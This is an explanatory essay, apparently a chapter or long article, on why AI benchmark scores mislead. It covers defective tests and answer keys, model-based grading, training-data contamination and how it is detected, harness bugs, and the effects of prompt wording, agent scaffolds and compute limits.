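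Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 items in the new version (99.4%). At least one system solved each item, so none is impossible. However, one of the two model-run audits began with failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it could find tests that wrongly reject those models' work more easily than tests that wrongly accept it. The other audit compared instructions with tests directly and helped the engineers identify and discard 33 items with inadequate tests. The remaining 642 should have few false fails, but their false-pass rate is less certain.

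### Scores that move while rankings hold

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 items that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal. Before release, its creators had people and models review the items and tried to cheat their own tests. Users still filed more than 50 fault reports within months. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) confirmed defects in 28 items, or 31%.

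In 57% of the defective items, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One item asked for a faster database query, but its tests also required every byte of the database file to stay the same, which the instructions didn't mention. In 43%, the item had broken since release because a website, a software package or something else it relied on had changed. In 29%, the computing environment was at fault, for instance because the agent had too little memory. Some items had more than one kind of defect.

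Buchanan and colleagues repaired the items, released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1, and ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 percentage points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. To compare the two rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If there are $n$ agents, none of them tied, and agent $i$ moves by $d_i$ places, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

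Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings a value near 0. The correlation here was 0.958, which is the value for 19 agents if 12 move two places each and the other seven keep their places.

The repairs helped some agents more than others. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, gained over 7 points more than the overall trend predicted and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost ground. Most of the repaired items were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that could rarely solve hard items, and some repairs stopped wrong answers from passing. Five items accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired items. Agents passed them at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterwards, because the old tests had often rejected valid solutions.

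Rankings on SWE-bench Verified were much less stable than those on Terminal-Bench. All 30 leading submissions changed rank under the stricter tests of Yu and colleagues, and 28 of 30 did under the looser tests of Aggarwal and Hu, some by as many as 10 places. This is probably because the SWE-bench Verified scores were closer together. The top five in the stricter-test study started within 2.4 points of one another, so a handful of items could reorder them, while the 19 agents on Terminal-Bench ranged from below 40% to far higher scores. Errors of this size are unlikely to rank a weak agent above a strong one, but they can easily change the order of two similar agents.

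### Wrong answer keys

Tests of knowledge need only a correct answer to each question, not test programs, but writing the answer key is harder than it sounds. MMLU was for years the standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge for language models. In 2024, researchers rechecked a sample of its questions, published as MMLU-Redux, and found errors in 6.49% of them, as cited in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). Errors at that rate mattered little while models were getting a third of the questions wrong, but they matter a good deal when the best models are within a few points of each other near the top of the scale.

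Expert-level questions are even harder to write correctly. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) reports a recheck of the exam by researchers at Alibaba, the company that develops the Qwen models. Specialists reviewed each question, answer and worked explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times to show where their answers disagreed with the key. The researchers approved 668 items as they stood and corrected another 1,143. They could not settle the remaining 689, often because the question depended on an unstated assumption or needed rarer expertise.

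One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next words, and the main model accepts or rejects them according to the probability it assigns them. The question asked what share of proposals to expect the main model to accept if the two models are identical. The correct answer is exactly 1, because identical models assign identical probabilities and the main model therefore accepts every proposal. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that tiny differences in how a chip does the arithmetic could make the copies disagree. But the question was about the method in theory, so a model that applied the method correctly was marked wrong.

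Correcting the items raised models' scores by about 7 to 10 points. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those whose wording or answer the reviewers had changed. Only the changed questions should affect the total, so these gains imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that affected marking. The researchers corrected or left unsettled far more items, 1,832 in all, but many of the corrections were only to the worked explanation, which does not affect the score. As with Terminal-Bench, the ranking hardly changed. The seven models in the main results finished in the same order on both versions, except that the corrections broke a tie.

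This check has the same weakness as the audits of coding benchmarks. Comparing models' answers with the key draws attention to questions that models seem to get wrong, but it doesn't flag a question when the key is wrong and the models make the same mistake. The specialists reviewed every item, which reduces the risk, but some of the measured gain may come from looking hardest at questions where a correction would raise scores.

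A model's high stated confidence in an answer that contradicts the key is also a good reason to check the key. GPT-5.2 had been very sure of many answers that the old key marked wrong. Calibration error measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

### Models as graders

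Grading a long medical explanation, or deciding whether a reply to a dangerous request reveals too much, takes more than an answer key or a set of test programs. Benchmarks of this kind often use a language model as the grader, usually with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major faults in 25.7% of the items. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%), where most answers are numbers, and highest in medicine (41.5%) and in safety and alignment (42.2%). About half of the faults flagged in the safety benchmarks concerned the grading, including unreliable model graders and incomplete rubrics.

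These figures also come from a model. People reviewed 56 of the major faults it reported and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partly correct findings. The true share of items with major faults may therefore be closer to a fifth, not counting any the model missed.

When grading open-ended conversation, strong models agree with human raters more than 80% of the time, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite. This doesn't show that the models grade accurately, because human raters disagree with each other and can make the same mistakes as a model. Even so, the agreement is often taken as evidence that models can replace people. Model graders also have systematic biases. Their marks can depend on the length of an answer, the order in which they see two answers, or the order of the points in the rubric. Random errors largely average out over many items, but a grader that prefers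 long answers will consistently favor a wordy system and pass a larger share of its wrong answers than of its rivals'.

Measured error rates are harder to find, because someone first has to establish the correct marks. Aggarwal and Hu measured error rates for a related task, judging tests instead of answers, using 206 coding items whose status earlier evidence had settled. Their pair of models flagged 89% of the tests that reject correct work and 4% of the sound tests. One of the pair, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged 94% of the faulty tests on its own, but also flagged 18% of the sound ones.

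The formula at the start of this section shows that a false-alarm rate of 18% is too high. Suppose that 20% of the tests in a benchmark are faulty. GPT-6.1 Sol would flag $0.20 \times 0.94 + 0.80 \times 0.18 = 33\%$ of them, and more than four in ten of those flags would be wrong. Counting only the tests that both models flag lowers the total to 21%, with about one flag in seven wrong. But Claude Opus 5.5 alone did exactly as well as the pair, so adding GPT-6.1 Sol didn't help. The 206 items were clear cases, and both models would probably make more mistakes on borderline ones.

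Grading by model can also fail for mundane reasons. Buchanan and colleagues helped check a collection of items from 29 benchmarks and found several whose graders rejected the reference solution because the software wrongly called an extra grading service. Running the reference solution through the grader would expose this fault at once. Submitting an empty answer is an equally easy way to test for the opposite fault, where the grader accepts an answer it should reject. Dan and colleagues used both checks on every item in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

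Models have made searching for faults much cheaper. Having five models audit 50 complex items costs under $15, according to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026). People still have to confirm the results, which took 404 hours of engineers' time for SWE-Bench Pro V2. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every published leaderboard should include the results of such audits, a list of the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items.

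Audits also go out of date. Twelve of the 28 faulty items in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had broken after release, and Buchanan and colleagues expect more to break as websites and software packages change. They recommend publishing benchmarks in numbered versions with a public record of every repair. Without the version number, a reader could think an agent had improved when its 12-point gain came from better tests.

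## Test questions in the training data

Contamination can make a score misleading even when the benchmark's questions and grading are sound. Language models learn from web text that includes public benchmarks, so some contamination is hard to avoid.

Training data can contain a test question as an exact copy, a paraphrase or a semantic duplicate. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. An exact copy repeats the question word for word. A paraphrase keeps James and his letters but rewords or translates the question. A semantic duplicate is the same problem with a different story, such as how many trays of rolls a baker delivers in a year if he takes three trays to each of two cafés twice a week. A model that has learned to solve the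 baker's problem can solve James's too, even though the two questions share almost no wording.

### How researchers look for leaked questions

The usual way to find test questions in training data is to search for runs of words that appear in both. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or word fragments. GPT-3's developers looked for shared 13-grams, and GPT-4's looked for matching strings of 50 characters. This takes little compute and finds exact copies, but it can miss a paraphrase that changes a word every so often, and a semantic duplicate may share no long run with the original. Exact matching also misses near-copies. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), a model whose training data had gone through an exact-match filter could still complete, word for word, about 40% of the passages tested. A looser filter cut that to about 1%.

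Embeddings help to find texts that mean the same thing. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Two texts can score high just because they share a topic, so a person or a model still has to read the closest matches and decide whether they pose the same problem.

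Both searches need the training data, which most commercial developers keep secret. The developers can run the searches themselves, and some do so thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, about five million pairs, by exact wording, near-duplicate search and meaning. Doing the same for the trillions of words in a large model's full training data would be far harder.

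Outsiders have to examine the model instead. Membership inference checks whether a model assigns a test question a suspiciously high probability, as it might if it had seen the text before. Both *BenchChecker* (2026) and *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) note that many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. Even when the probabilities are available, they can be weak evidence. According to research cited in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), modern models often give similar probabilities to texts they have and have not seen, and small changes of wording can affect the result.

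A more direct test is to ask the model to recite the answer. A correct answer doesn't prove contamination, because some details are easy to guess. *Cross-Context Verification* cites an experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench items and up to 53% of the time for code outside the benchmark. Only the gap between the two rates suggests contamination. Failure to recite the answer doesn't rule out contamination either, because a model may remember the idea of a fix without its wording. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that successful patches from leading models shared little text with the human ones, and concludes only that the models weren't copying them verbatim.

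The last approach is to compare scores on old questions with scores on new ones. GPT-4 solved all ten programming-contest problems in a set from before 2021 and none in a more recent set, according to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024). The gap is hard to explain by chance, but the newer problems might have been harder. The comparison also misses semantic duplicates in the training data if they raise both scores equally.

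Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, garbled benchmark questions. Copies of a model deleted parts of each question, reworded it and added irrelevant text, and another copy answered from the combined result. Several models sometimes did better this way than when a single copy was told to pass the question on intact. The researchers suspect that scattered clues helped the models recall the benchmark. The evidence is weak because they used only 100 questions, and because several garbled versions may give a model more chances to understand a question than one clean version does.

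### Up to 3,162 copies of one test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of exact copies by training models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. MATH has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and each read about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, the amount that a well-known rule recommends for getting the best results from a given amount of computing.

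Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about the same as models trained on none. With around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies is a very large dose, about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's. Even a single copy made the worked solutions much easier for the models to predict, though this didn't show in the scores.

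The researchers then made two new versions of the questions, one with the text reworded but the numbers unchanged, and one with only the numbers changed. Accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, however many copies of the original a model had seen. The models had learned to recite the solutions without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere.

Recitation is also fragile. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the likeliest one. At temperature 0 it always picks the likeliest. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen ten copies or fewer, but it cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. This is because one wrong token can throw off the whole recitation. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will finish a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution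 only 2% of the time. More generally, if $p_t$ is the probability of the correct token at position $t$, the chance of reciting a solution of $T$ tokens is

$$P(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t=\exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_t\Big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_t=-\log p_t\approx E+A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

The approximation on the right fitted most of the models. $E$ is the uncertainty that never goes away, and $\alpha$ is how quickly the rest shrinks as the recitation continues. When $E$ is well above zero, the model has almost no chance of reciting a long solution to the end. After training on many copies of the test, $E$ is close to zero. If $\alpha$ is also greater than 1, the total uncertainty stays finite however long the solution is, so the model has a fair chance of finishing. Raising the temperature $\tau$ is roughly like replacing $\alpha$ with $\alpha/\tau$, which can be below 1 even when $\alpha$ is above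 1.

A large drop in a model's score at a higher temperature suggests cheating, but more random word choices also hurt genuine problem-solving. A test based on temperature would therefore need a comparison with a model that hasn't seen the questions.

The main limitation is that these models were tiny and could hardly do competition mathematics, so they could only get answers right from memory. A capable model might use a leaked solution as a hint, or might solve the problem without it, and the experiment can't show either. It also covers only one benchmark, and Schaeffer and colleagues trained just one model for each combination of size and dose. They found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold may be lower than 100 for large models.

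### The same problem in different words

Exact copies of test questions are easier to find than semantic duplicates, which ask the same thing in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates in the training data of Ai2's Olmo 3, which is public. They computed embeddings for a 1% sample of the text from pretraining, the main phase of training, and for all the data from the later phases, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each benchmark item, they took up to 100 of the closest matches in each of five datasets and had a Gemini model judge whether each match posed the same problem, posed a broader one that included it, or supplied the key idea.

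Every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a list containing other lists. The training data included a function that does this, written differently and with different names.

The CodeForces figure is less certain than it looks. On 190 human-labelled pairs, the judge missed 30% of one looser class of CodeForces duplicates and counted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. At the 5.5% rate, an item with 100 unrelated matches would almost always get at least one false duplicate, since $1-0.945^{100}\approx 0.997$. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs and probably removed many of these errors. But the search covered only a sample of the pretraining data, so it must have missed some real duplicates.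 The MBPP result is more reliable, because 40% of the close matches were duplicates, far more than the judge's mistakes could explain.

Published filters would have removed very few of these pairs:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3, 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
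| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work, because Ai2 had already filtered this data and the remaining pairs were mostly the kind that filters miss. But ordinary filtering had also missed exact copies of about half the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Ai2 used to evaluate the model. Ai2 has since corrected this.

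Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how duplicates affect scores. They split MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, into two halves and gave Olmo 3 extra training on duplicates of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR items made almost no difference. The results varied by benchmark. Semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen half of MBPP by 7 points, but they either had no effect on ZebraLogic scores or lowered them.

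In a more realistic experiment with a smaller proportion of duplicates, the researchers mixed 500 semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items, into a set of 10,000 training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on a clean set on the other 125 items, which had no duplicates in the training data. For Olmo 3, the gap appeared only after repeated passes through the data, and over half of it arose because the clean model had got worse.

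"Realistic" also needs qualification. The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples came from MBPP, whose simple exercises are common in programming material. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. They also duplicated 125 items at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training set.

The researchers call the gains "shallow" because they mostly didn't carry over to related tests, but the evidence for this is thin. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective-story test they paired with MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. They paired ZebraLogic with science questions, which are not much like logic puzzles. Broader learning did appear on HumanEval, the best-matched control and the only one that could readily have detected it. HumanEval is another set of Python exercises, and the score on it rose from 55%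 to 67% after training on duplicates of MBPP.

### What three models remembered of SWE-bench

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified partly because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has hidden tests that require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and predicted that the hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

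The 31 items account for about 6 percentage points on a 500-item benchmark. Some may have been lucky guesses, and in the Django case the model's answer seems to have come from the project's release notes in its training data rather than from the benchmark. The release notes still gave it an advantage over a programmer who had only the description.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item. It gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out details by varying its questions. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer, and people reviewed the transcripts that OpenAI published.

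All three models reproduced parts of some items, but the published examples are not equally strong evidence that the models saw the benchmark in training. Gemini received only an item's identifier and returned the problem, the corrected code and the exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a hint that revealed much of the fix, but its answer included a condition about passwords that wasn't in the hint. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code that the human fix had deleted. Those lines were in a public library before the fix, so Claude may have remembered them from there without seeing the benchmark.

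OpenAI did not publish how many items each model recalled, and it didn't run the same questioning on problems newer than the models. The probe therefore shows that the models had seen some answers, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI also avoided models that reason at length before answering. It acknowledged that the three models differed in ability, so they can't be ranked by how much they revealed.

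Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect by disguising the code. They renamed files, functions and classes throughout each project, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They also reworded the issue, reordered functions, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. Most of the drop came from the new names, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

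Disguised code could be harder to work with. To test this, the researchers disguised 110 items newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's score stayed at 17.27%, or 19 items solved. But if the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer items, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't confirm it.

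### How large the effect is

Even when a question is found in the training data, its effect on the score has to be measured separately. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this effect for facts that a model could not work out for itself. Singh created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values and an arbitrary code that determined which value was right. Two versions of each model learned the codes for opposite halves of the tasks, so Singh could compare their results on the same task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a chance level of 25%, even though each version had seen each of its facts 64 times. The gain survived paraphrasing almost intact. This is compatible with the collapse that Schaeffer and colleagues saw, because a model needs the right opening words to recite a memorised passage but can use a fact it has learned however the question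 is worded.

There is a good case that exposure to test questions during training often matters less than people fear. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted multiple-choice questions into training data and tracked the effect as training continued. When a model with 774 million parameters was trained on the recommended amount of data, including each question four times raised accuracy on those questions by about 15 points. But developers now train many models on far more data than that. With each question included 12 times, a smaller model gained 18 points at twice the recommended amount of data but showed no detectable gain at 15 times the recommended amount.

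Later training had overwritten the model's memory of the questions. In another run, the researchers inserted the questions early and then kept training on fresh text. After another five times the recommended amount of text, even questions repeated 144 times gave no detectable advantage. When the later training repeated the same text instead, some of the memory remained. The researchers also tested OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Training on the questions four times raised its scores by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

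Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, the share of an update from step $t_1$ that directly survives at step $t_2$ is

$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, about 5% of a training update is left after 100,000 steps. Using this formula, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B, a much larger model, had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end of training. The true share may be higher, because forgetting in their experiments was faster than the formula predicts. The argument is strongest for questions that appear early in training. It gives little reason to expect forgetting of questions from the last stages, where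 developers often add worked problems and where Spiesberger and colleagues ran their experiments.

An older study also found a modest effect. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that closely matched those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% by chance, and they solved slightly more of the new problems than the old in 15 minutes. The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new set. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop, and even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved over half of the new problems.

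The researchers think that strong models had learned arithmetic well enough not to need the leaked answers. Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, which supports this view because the company is unlikely to have protected only one model from contamination. But GSM1k could only detect memorization of particular questions. A model trained on thousands of semantic duplicates of GSM8K would do well on both tests, just as Olmo 3 improved on both halves of MuSR.

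These results suggest that a few copies of test questions early in a long training run probably add little to a model's score, while problems similar to the test questions near the end can add several points or more. Nobody outside the companies that build the leading commercial models can say how many points either adds to those models' scores.

### Cheating or learning

Training on semantic duplicates of test questions is closer to studying old exam papers than to stealing the exam. A programmer who has flattened many lists is better at flattening lists, and it would be odd to say that this skill doesn't count. Spiesberger and colleagues take this objection seriously. Developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training, and a model that does common tasks well is useful even if it can't handle strange ones. The researchers reply that people should then stop presenting the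 scores as evidence of ability on unfamiliar problems.

That seems right, so the answer depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. A model that has practised thousands of routine Python functions deserves its high MBPP score if a company needs more functions like them, but the same practice ruins the test for a researcher who wants to know whether the model can reason through a kind of puzzle it has never met. The disguised projects are another example. A model's knowledge of Django's file names helps someone who maintains a Django site but not a company with private code, so that company should pay more attention to the lower score.

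Reciting a fix is harder to defend. If a model produces "edit_only" because it memorized a later release, its answer is not evidence that it could have designed the repair, and people need tools that can repair bugs that haven't already been fixed.

### Keeping questions out of training

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue that keeping test questions private prevents only the leak of the questions themselves. In their example, a private medical benchmark is based on published case reports, so a model can still have been trained on the reports and remember the diagnoses. Questions are also difficult to keep private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer. Zhang and colleagues assumed that developers would not train on GSM1k, but kept some problems in reserve in case that assumption was wrong.

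A canary string is a long, unique code that a public benchmark's creators put in every file so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022. It works only if every copy carries the code and every developer filters for it. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, models including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced the BIG-bench code. This proves that the code was in their training data, but not that the questions were, because blog posts about evaluation also contain the code.

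Google searches for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering on the codes. A commenter on the post who has direct knowledge of Gemini says this is the stronger method because it also catches copies without a code. The post's author thinks it is weaker because it can miss discussions of a benchmark that don't quote the questions. A developer could use both methods, since they catch different things, but neither would catch the baker's version of James's letters.

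A third defence is to use questions newer than the model. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding recent questions, and SWE-rebench does the same with software repairs. New questions can't have been in older training data, so this works well against exact copies and paraphrases. It's less effective against familiar types of problem, because a new question can follow a pattern that is common in the training data. The supply of new questions is limited, as Chen and colleagues point out, and each batch is useful only until developers train the next models. An agent with internet access can also look up a new question during the test, which no control on training data prevents.

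When a benchmark has leaked, developers can remove the affected items from the score. *SWE Atlas* notes that Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7 on three versions of SWE-bench. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a model that estimates how likely it is that each patch came from memory. Items flagged for any model in the comparison are excluded for all of them. This is fairer than giving each model its own exclusions, but the detection relies on recognisable wording, so it's better at catching copied fixes than remembered ideas.

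Spiesberger and colleagues recommend publishing the main score with a second one from a related test on which the model does well above chance. If only the main score rises, practice on that benchmark is a likely reason. Angulo and colleagues want every published score to come with a list of the kinds of contamination the developer checked for, and their form accepts "unknown" as an answer. For most commercial models, an outsider filling it in would have to write "unknown" for the training data.

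## How set-up and chance move a score

A benchmark with sound questions that no model has seen can still give a wrong score if the harness has a bug. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in one of the most widely used harnesses, which is maintained by the non-profit research group EleutherAI. They were using it to grade MATH, the competition problems in their contamination experiment, and it marked only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions correct.

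Each MATH solution marks its final answer with a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The error occurred because the harness unnecessarily removed this command before passing the answer to a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal. That program needed the command to find the answer, so it couldn't read a bare fraction such as $\tfrac{9}{7}$ and gave a correct answer zero. The developers fixed the bug in August 2025, and all the reference solutions now pass. MATH scores computed with the faulty code may be too low. Two models scored with the same faulty version may still be ranked correctly, but scores from before and after the fix aren't comparable.

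Coding harnesses have more parts that can break. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found a test runner that started up to 128 parallel processes for small test files, crashed, and reported that no tests had run. On 47 items, the program that reads test results lost some failures. In 44 runs, an agent edited a file that the hidden tests also change, so the harness couldn't install the tests and failed the patch. Running the reference solution probably wouldn't have exposed this conflict, because it occurred only when an agent's patch edited such a file.

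### The prompt and the scaffold

Other differences in set-up come from choices on which reasonable people differ, such as how to word the instructions. Older models could be extremely sensitive to wording. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites research from 2024 in which the format of the prompt alone moved scores by up to 76 points on some tasks. Part of the explanation is that a correct answer gets no credit if the harness cannot read its format. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which analyses 140,000 answers from four models, found that much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether the harness could read the answer.

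Small changes to the text of a question affect newer models less, but still lower their scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks and rewordings to popular benchmarks without changing the right answers. They sorted the changes into four groups and measured the most harmful change in each. Averaged over the groups and six multiple-choice benchmarks, these changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.6 points and GPT-5's by 5.1 points. These are worst-case figures, and some of the loss may be chance because the researchers ran each version only once. They also ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum.

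A single change of this kind altered the ranking of six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the problem, since two closely matched models can swap places by chance. The rank correlation with the original order was about 0.9 after researchers split words or added spaces around punctuation, but only about 0.65 after they put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.

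Rewording the instructions may affect a score less than corrupting the question does. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models correctly answered 97–99% of questions from the American law-school entrance test, whether they were given no special instructions, asked to act as an expert, or told to use a strict answer format. The prompts had little room to raise scores that high, but they could have lowered them and did not.

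For an agent, the choice of scaffold can matter much more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model, on SWE-bench Verified, where it averaged 63.5% over ten runs in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in a more elaborate one. The gap seems to have narrowed for stronger models. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The Opus range combines two versions of the model, so it is only a rough guide to the scaffold's effect. One exception is Grok 4, which gained 14 to 16 points when it moved to a scaffold from its developer, xAI, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

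In the cleanest comparison, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the same 642 repaired items. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. All nine scores were above 84%, which limited how far apart they could be. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved item in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, for nearly the same score.

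Whether the scaffold also changes the ranking of models depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well rankings from different scaffolds agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, but that figure is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, even though a change of scaffold nearly doubled GPT-5.4's score there, so a scaffold can apparently change scores a lot and leave the ranking mostly intact.

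A company that plans to buy Claude Code needs the score of the model running in that scaffold. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for each pair of model and agent. A researcher who wants to compare the models themselves should run them in the same scaffold, or better, in several. Even a shared scaffold can favour a model that was trained in it. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it in a scaffold called R2E-Gym. It scored 3 points higher there than in a minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote so that no model in their study could have been trained in it.

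Two scores on the same benchmark can come from different tests. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* documentation, Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 items because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. GPT-5's published score covered 477. Leaving out 16 items could change a score by 3.2 points at most, and probably changes it by far less, since models had solved 11 of them in other evaluators' runs. Epoch AI made a larger change in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and token limits together. Scores rose significantly, so it re-evaluated the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart.

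### Memory, time and refusals

An agent's score can also depend on how much memory its computer has. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard and up to 6% of items were failing because of computer errors. Each item has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down an agent's environment if it exceeded that amount even briefly, while the company hosting the test runs for the official leaderboard allowed short overruns.

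Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, compares runs of the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit. Computer errors fell with each increase in resources, from 5.8% of runs under the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. But the score didn't change significantly between the strictest setting and three times the recommendation ($p = 0.40$, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 40% of the time). Most of the agents that crashed under the strict limit had been heading for a wrong answer anyway.

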